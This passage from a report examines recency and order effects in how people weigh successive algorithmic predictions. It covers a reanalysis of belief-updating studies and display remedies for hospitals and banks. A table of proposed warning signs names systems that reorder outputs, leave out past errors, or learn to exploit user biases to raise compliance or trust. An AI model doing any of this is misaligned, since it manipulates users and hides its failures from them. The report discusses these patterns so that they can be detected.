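The original finding that people update about half as much as they should therefore combines many reports that stayed the same with a smaller number that changed by roughly the right amount. The reanalysis treats the last slope, 0.95, as a description of the reports, not a measure of learning. It doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, because rounding can make a report change more than the belief behind it. Suppose someone's belief rises by 5 points after each correct answer, but they report it to the nearest 10. Their report will rise by 10 points after every second correct answer, twice as much as their belief rose after that answer.

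Participants were more likely to change their reports after surprising outcomes. The odds of a change almost doubled when the gap between the outcome and the participant's belief was 50 points wider. Participants who never changed their reports were about 30 points from the assistant's true accuracy at both the beginning and the end of a task, while the others started 31 points away and ended 21 points away. But a participant may leave a report unchanged because their belief changed only slightly, or because they are tired of moving the slider.

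The reanalysis also fitted 18 models to each participant's sequence of ten reports. The main comparison used the 13 models that predict a whole sequence from the opening belief, and it could classify 656 sequences. A model with no updating fitted best in 35.5% of them, while a model that discounts old outcomes and can also underweight all the evidence fitted best in only 3.7%. This does not necessarily show that few people favour recent outcomes.

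To check whether the method could identify the right model, the reanalysis simulated 25 sequences from each of seven models and fitted the candidates again. It recovered the no-update model 60% of the time but the discounting model only 4% of the time. A rate based on 25 simulations is imprecise, but it suggests that the method would have identified very few discounters even if every participant had discounted old outcomes. The 3.7% is therefore almost no evidence of how common recency bias was.

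Ten outcomes are too few to distinguish recency bias from a tendency to give every outcome too little weight. Suppose the bank clerk starts out expecting 80% accuracy, with the confidence of ten past observations, and then sees a hit, a miss, two hits, a miss, a hit, a miss, a hit, a miss and a hit. A clerk with recency bias who reduces the weight of all earlier outcomes by 10% each time a new one arrives would end with a belief of 71.8%. A clerk with no recency bias who gives every outcome only 65% of its proper weight would end at 72.1%. Their beliefs would never differ by more than 2 percentage points, and rounding their reports to the nearest 5 would hide most of that difference.

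Before running a test, an organisation should simulate users with and without a recency bias and check that its analysis can tell them apart. It should also prefer simple models. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* found that models with fewer parameters were generally easier to recover, and that separate learning rates for wins and losses were especially hard to identify. If only short sequences are available, an order-swap test is better because it compares the average judgments of large groups without classifying individuals.

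An order-swap test should still measure decisions as well as stated beliefs. In the reanalysis, participants changed their stated beliefs on 30% of the trials where they let the assistant answer and 33% of those where they answered themselves, so these changes were only loosely connected to whether they used the assistant. A clerk might leave a slider at 80% after two recent misses but start checking every alert by hand, which a survey would miss. The test should therefore record whether the clerk follows the next alert, and that alert should be the same for everyone so that the answers are comparable.

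## How to present predictions so that their order matters less

When nurses give the last risk score too much weight, a hospital can train them or change how the screen shows the scores. Training did not remove the recency effect in the study by Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, so the screen is the better place to start. The right change depends on the kind of sequence. For example, hiding earlier scores makes sense when one model has revised its forecast, but when four models have scored the same patient, it would discard three of the four scores.

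### Showing separate predictions together

If four models finish at different times, the hospital can hold the scores until all four are ready and then show them side by side. The nurse then has no reason to form an estimate after the first score and adjust it three times.

*Simultaneous versus sequential information processing* (Hoffman, Kagel and Levin, 2011) compared the two kinds of display with 167 students. Each student imagined having a 30% chance of a genetic disorder and taking the same test at two laboratories. The test is positive for 80% of people with the disorder and 10% of people without it. One result was positive and the other negative. The positive result multiplies the odds of having the disorder by 8 and the negative one multiplies them by 2/9, so the correct probability is 43.2% in either order.

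| How the results arrived | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both together | 43.3% | 20 points |
| Positive, then negative | 36.7% | 25 points |
| Negative, then positive | 47.5% | 26 points |

The 11-point gap between the two orders is a significant recency effect. Hoffman and colleagues attribute it to people adjusting their estimates too little after the first result. After a positive first result, the average estimate was 60.5% instead of the correct 77.4%, and after a negative one it was 29.6% instead of 8.7%.

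The students who saw both results together were right on average, but their individual answers ranged from 8% to 90%. Most answers were still inaccurate, though not in a consistent direction. The other students also gave an estimate after each result, so we can't tell how much of the recency effect came from how the results were displayed and how much from having to answer twice.

Showing predictions all at once may not be enough when there is a lot to read, because people still have to read a long page in some order. Pinsker studied how investors revise their beliefs and found recency effects in every condition. With 40 pieces of information, the effect was larger when the pieces arrived one at a time, but it remained when they appeared together.

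Showing predictions at the same time seems to work well when there are only two sources. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw snow forecasts from two sources at the same time and gave them equal weight.

Holding scores back until every model has finished makes the nurse wait for the slowest one. The hospital could set a time limit and then show whatever scores are ready, with empty rows for the models still running. Without the empty rows, two scores of 60 and 70 would look like a complete answer.

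If one model's score always appears at the bottom of the screen, any extra weight nurses give to the last score always goes to that model. Randomizing the positions spreads the extra weight across models but doesn't remove it for any one patient, and a nurse who expects a model's score in its usual place may misread the screen.

Sarnoff suggests showing people all the evidence at once if its order affects their beliefs. But most of Sarnoff's participants showed almost no order effect, and Sarnoff raises the possibility that such people form sounder or more lasting beliefs when they receive evidence gradually. Nobody has tested this with algorithmic advice, but the possibility is a reason to measure the order effect before redesigning the screen.

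### A combined estimate with its spread

The hospital could also average the scores for the nurse. The average of 60, 70, 50 and 90 is 67.5 whatever their order, so a nurse who sees only the average can't overweight the last score.

An average can look more precise than it is. The four scores average 67.5, which is 2.5 points below a threshold of 70 for calling a doctor. Their standard deviation is 17 points, so the average has a standard error of about 8.5 points, more than three times its distance from the threshold. Someone who sees only the average could mistake it for a clear reason not to call. The screen should therefore also show at least the lowest and highest scores. Even a narrow range doesn't prove that the average is accurate, because the models may share errors.

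An average can also hide a good reason for disagreement. If only the model that gave 90 had access to the latest blood test, equal weights are wrong. To notice this, the nurse needs to see each model's score and the data it used.

*First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries shown before or after user reviews. The summaries influenced people's ratings more when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The overall effect of order was clear, at four to five times its standard error for both attitudes and purchase intentions, but the comparison between summaries and reviews was exploratory.

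If a summary covers the same reviews that someone then reads, it adds little information, and the extra influence it gets from being shown first is a distortion. But the average of four equally accurate, independent models is the best estimate available, so a nurse who anchors on it does well. The hospital should show the combined estimate first if it has good evidence for how much weight to give each model, and otherwise show the separate scores first.

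### One judgment at the end

Asking for a single judgment after all the scores have arrived is an easy change, and it removed the recency effect for Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors and for the children in Schlottmann's study. It may not improve accuracy, because jurors who assessed the defence evidence as a block at the end gave judgments well below what their own ratings implied.

Qiao and Lagnado suggest that rating the strength of each item may have helped the jurors who responded step by step to think more carefully. A hospital could borrow the idea by asking nurses to note how much they trust each model before they see any scores. The nurses would then give their risk estimate only at the end, though this combination is untested.

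Estimating step by step can also help when the items are different kinds of quantity, such as the weight and colour of a diamond, because people don't have to combine everything at once. Risk scores on a common scale are easier to combine, so nurses would lose less by waiting until they have seen all the scores before making an estimate.

### Self-review

Some people have to update as they go, for example when a patient's condition can't wait, but they could still check their conclusion before acting on it. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, studied auditors judging whether a company could stay in business. Staff auditors showed recency, but a simple technique for reviewing their own judgments eliminated it. Auditors who used the technique were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgment.

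This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on professionals doing a realistic version of their job. It worked where training had failed, although the two studies used different tasks. Ashton and Kennedy also explain that correcting the first judgment matters because senior auditors start from the conclusions of junior staff, whose bias can end up in the final report.

A second reviewer is a less certain safeguard. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced recency effects, which suggests that a senior reviewer might catch errors caused by order. But Pei and colleagues found order effects only among experienced tax professionals.

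In a self-review, the nurse could look at all four scores again and ask whether the estimate would be the same if the scores had arrived in reverse order. The main risk is that nurses will complete the review without reconsidering their estimates. A hospital can check for this by recording how often nurses change their estimates during the review, and whether the changes bring the estimates closer to the benchmark.

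### Showing how a forecast has changed

When a model's forecast changes, people could make the opposite mistake and hold on to the old figure. Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments suggest that this is a small problem. After the second forecast, students said how much snow they expected, and Burgeno and Joslyn estimated how much each forecast contributed to their answers. The last column repeats the best weights calculated earlier from the main trials.

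| Experiment | Effect of one more inch in Monday's forecast | Effect of one more inch in Tuesday's forecast | Tuesday's share of the total | Best weight on Tuesday's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 inches | 0.83 inches | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.04 inches | 0.85 inches | 96% | 150% |
| 3 | 0.13 inches | 0.79 inches | 86% | 50% |

Students treated the new forecast as a replacement for the old one, although nobody had told them it used newer data. They hardly adjusted for whether past revisions had been too large or too small. By the benchmark in the last column, the students in the third experiment had a recency bias, though few people would notice a pattern in the revisions in eight trials. If a model's revisions are systematically too large or too small, its developers should correct them before anyone sees the forecast.

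Repeating the latest forecast does not greatly strengthen or weaken recency bias. In the second and third experiments, half the students saw Tuesday's forecast again when they made their decision, and this had no significant effect.

Showing the history affects decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students advised closing schools 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. A change of forecast can be a useful warning that the outcome is uncertain, but it can also mislead. Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* describes research by Maglio and Polman in which passers-by heard that the chance of an extinction had been revised to 30%. Those who heard it had been revised up felt the extinction was about 36% closer than those who heard it had been revised down. If the forecast makes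 full use of the data, the direction of the last revision should make no difference.

A probability shows people directly how uncertain a prediction is. In Burgeno and Joslyn's 2023 experiment, 398 students each made 130 decisions about whether to close schools, using snow forecasts based on historical records. Half also saw the probability of 6 inches or more. Students lost 2 points for closing and 6 for wrongly staying open, so they should have closed whenever the probability was above one third. Those who saw the probabilities trusted the forecasts more and made slightly better choices. Their average expected loss compared with the best choice was 1.43 points per decision, versus 1.47 for the other students.

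Probabilities help only if they are reliable. Some students in the first snow experiment also received probabilities and did not benefit, but those probabilities were unreliable. Heavy snow followed half the time whether the stated probability was 30% or 60%.

In the 2023 experiment, trust was also slightly higher when revisions were larger, which contradicts the earlier results. Larger revisions tended to come when heavy snow was likely, so the students may have been reacting to clearer cases. Either way, fear of losing trust is a poor reason to withhold an update.

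### Saying why a forecast changed

A short reason for each change, such as "risk raised from 0.62 to 0.71 after the 2 p.m. blood test", should help people see that the new figure replaces the old one, though none of these forecasting experiments tested this. Giving a reason could also lead to double counting. A nurse who reads that the blood test raised the risk by 0.09 may raise the new score further for the same test. The screen should show that the new score already includes the result. If the model ran again without new data, the screen should show that too, because the change is then only noise.

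Dating each prediction lets readers tell whether the last one on the page is also the newest. In *"Order Effects" Revisited*, auditors who evaluated mixed evidence without dates gave more weight to the items they read last. The study distinguishes this recency effect from a trend effect, in which people respond to the order of the events themselves.

For algorithmic advice, the most useful time to show is the data cutoff. Four models that ran between 2:01 and 2:09 on the same 2 p.m. data are equally up to date, but showing when each one finished would suggest that the last one used the newest data.

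### Separate thresholds to start and stop an alert

An alert can exaggerate a small revision by turning it into a change of instructions. Suppose a model updates a patient's risk score every hour, giving 0.62, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.73.

| Score | One threshold at 0.70 | Start at 0.70, stop below 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 | Off | Off |
| 0.71 | On | On |
| 0.64 | Off | On |
| 0.73 | On | On |

With one threshold, the alert changes state three times. With separate thresholds, it changes once, and it starts just as early.

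With separate thresholds, however, the alert takes longer to stop. If the next scores are 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58, the single threshold ends the alert at 0.66, while the separate thresholds keep it on for another two hours. The alert also depends on earlier scores, so a patient at 0.64 has an alert if their score was recently 0.71, but not if it is rising from 0.50. The screen should therefore show the current score and the time the alert began beside the alert.

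Averaging the last two scores would be a worse way to steady this alert. The averages are 0.665, 0.675 and 0.685, so the alert would never start.

To choose the gap between the thresholds, the hospital can run the model repeatedly on unchanged data and see how much the score varies. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.04 and the patient's true risk stays at 0.70. With a single threshold at 0.70, each new score is equally likely to fall on either side, so the alert turns on or off about half the time. A stopping threshold of 0.60 is 2.5 standard deviations lower, so a score would fall below it by chance only 0.6% of the time. If a needless alert does a lot of harm, a narrower gap may be better.

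This rule is meant for revisions by one model. If the same four numbers came from four equally accurate, independent models, the right figure would be their average, 0.675, and there should be no alert.

### Summarising a track record

A bank clerk who sees a fraud detector's latest five alerts, the last two of them wrong, may judge the detector by those two. A recap of its accuracy over many cases gives every case the same weight. A recap helped people in the bidding game described earlier, but it summarised profits rather than an algorithm's accuracy.

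Herold and colleagues suggest giving users calibrated summaries of an AI's performance and displays that put streaks in context, but they did not test either idea. Their participants saw eight results at once and hardly reacted to the order, so order may matter little in a short list if all the results appear together.

A recap can also hide a real decline if it averages over a long period. Suppose the detector was right on 855 of its first 900 alerts, or 95%, but on only 80 of the next 100. Its accuracy has fallen by 15 points, yet the average over all 1,000 alerts is still 93.5%.

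The latest ten alerts would also be too few to show reliably whether accuracy has fallen, because a detector that is still 95% accurate will get at least two out of ten wrong about 9% of the time. A useful window lies in between. The table shows what different windows would display, on average, 50 alerts after accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

| Window | Typical chance error before the fall | Accuracy displayed 50 alerts after the fall |
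| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest 25 alerts | 4 points | 80% |
| Latest 100 alerts | 2 points | 88% |
| Latest 400 alerts | 1 point | 93% |
| All 950 alerts | 0.7 points | 94% |

A bank can choose the window by deciding how large a fall in accuracy would make it act, then finding the number of alerts at which the chance error is about a third of that fall. For a fall from 95% to 88%, this gives about 90 alerts. The bank should fix the window before looking at the results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can usually find one that makes the model look good or bad.

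The display should then compare the recent window with the longer record and give a range for each. In this example, it would show 80% for the latest 100 alerts (71% to 87%) and 95% for the 900 before them (93% to 96%). The ranges don't overlap, so the clerk can see that the decline is probably real. For very short records, "8 of 10 correct" is less misleading than "80%".

The latest cases in a recent window may include only those whose outcomes were quick to confirm, so the display should say how many are still pending. An average also counts a severe error the same as a trivial one. The display should count severe errors separately over the same period, or the clerk will learn about them only from the most recent and most memorable case.

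A new version of the model should get its own line in the record, with the old record still visible. The updated detector discussed earlier has 400 old alerts and 10 new ones. If 8 of the 10 are correct, the best estimate of its accuracy is about 88%, give or take 9 points. Resetting the display to "80%" would make the clerk too pessimistic, and merging the two records would make the new version look far better tested than it is.

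### When a vendor chooses the order

The same effects give a vendor a reason to arrange a demonstration so that it ends well. Suppose a fraud detector is right on 16 of 20 alerts. A buyer who starts out expecting 80% accuracy and has a learning rate of 0.2 would end up expecting 98% if the four misses came first and 41% if they came last. Judging by the experiments on early and late errors, real buyers probably react much less than this, but even a small effect creates the incentive.

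Freel and colleagues list six design patterns that may inflate trust, and propose a safeguard for each.

| Warning sign | Proposed safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| The system reorders outputs so that accurate ones come last | Timestamps, chronological display by default, and logs that flag artificial ordering |
| A session ends with a summary or a very confident output | Summaries that reflect the full history, and audits for omitted errors |
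| Reassuring outputs arrive near the end | Logs of timing, and audits for patterns of nudging |
| Factual claims have no sources | Citations, confidence intervals and access to the evidence |
| Past errors or users' corrections are missing | Tamper-proof logs of errors, corrections and overrides |
| The system learns to exploit biases to increase engagement or compliance | Audits of what the system optimises, and limits on training it to increase trust |

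Designers can produce most of these patterns without meaning to deceive anyone. A closing summary, for instance, is a form of the recap recommended above, but it is a warning sign if it leaves out the incorrect predictions.

Freel and colleagues also want regulators to look at both the field a system is used in and how it interacts with people. The European Union's AI Act classifies risk mainly by field, so a system in a low-risk field could distort trust without attracting regulators' attention.

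These proposals go well beyond the evidence. Freel and colleagues did not test manipulation, and they describe the six patterns as hypotheses. The proposals rest on one experiment with a single short session and mostly Western participants. Its evidence that a late severe error does more harm than an early one was borderline.

A vendor who keeps a chronological log can still choose which cases to run last. A buyer can prevent this by shuffling the cases or, better, by supplying them. Shuffling does not help if the vendor has left out the failures, and leaving them out is likely to mislead a buyer more than any order could. The buyer should ask for every result from a period the buyer chooses, and should decide after reading the full record, not straight after the last case.

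### Which remedies have been tested with algorithms

Little of this advice comes from experiments with algorithms. *First Impressions* tested the position of an AI summary. Herold and colleagues showed that people hardly react to order when an AI's results appear all at once, but they didn't compare this with showing the results one at a time.

The evidence for the other remedies comes from different tasks. Results from students judging medical tests support showing items together, results from mock jurors and children support asking for a single judgment at the end, results from auditors support self-review, and results from bidders support recaps. Snow forecasts are the closest to algorithmic advice because the forecasts people receive in real life come from weather models.

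The advice on alert thresholds, windows and version marks comes from calculating what a display would contain. These calculations don't show how people would react to the display, so an organisation should test each remedy, for example with the order-swap test described earlier.

| Kind of sequence | Likely distortion | Remedy | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate predictions about one case | Too much weight on the last score, or on the first if it becomes an anchor | Show all scores together with their average and range, and ask for one judgment | Swap the order of the scores and compare final estimates |
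| Separate predictions that can't wait for each other | Too much weight on the latest score | Self-review of all the scores before acting | Compare estimates before and after the review with the benchmark |
| Revisions of one forecast | Reading a trend into the changes, or failing to correct for revisions that are usually too large or too small | Correct the forecast first, then show the latest figure, its probability and the reason for the change | Keep the latest figure fixed and vary the earlier one |
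| Alerts based on revisions | Repeated changes of instruction after small revisions | Separate thresholds to start and stop | Replay past scores, and count both the changes and the extra time spent on alert |
| A track record from one version | Overreaction to the latest miss, or a long average that hides a decline | A recent window of fixed length beside the long record, with ranges | Show the same results with the misses early or late, then simulate a real decline |
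| A track record across versions | Treating the old record as fully valid, or as worthless | A separate line for each version and a combined estimate | Ask users how accurate they expect the new version to be, and compare with the combined estimate |
| A vendor's demonstration | Too much trust after a strong finish | Cases that the buyer selects and shuffles, and a full record | Have separate groups rate the same cases in different orders |
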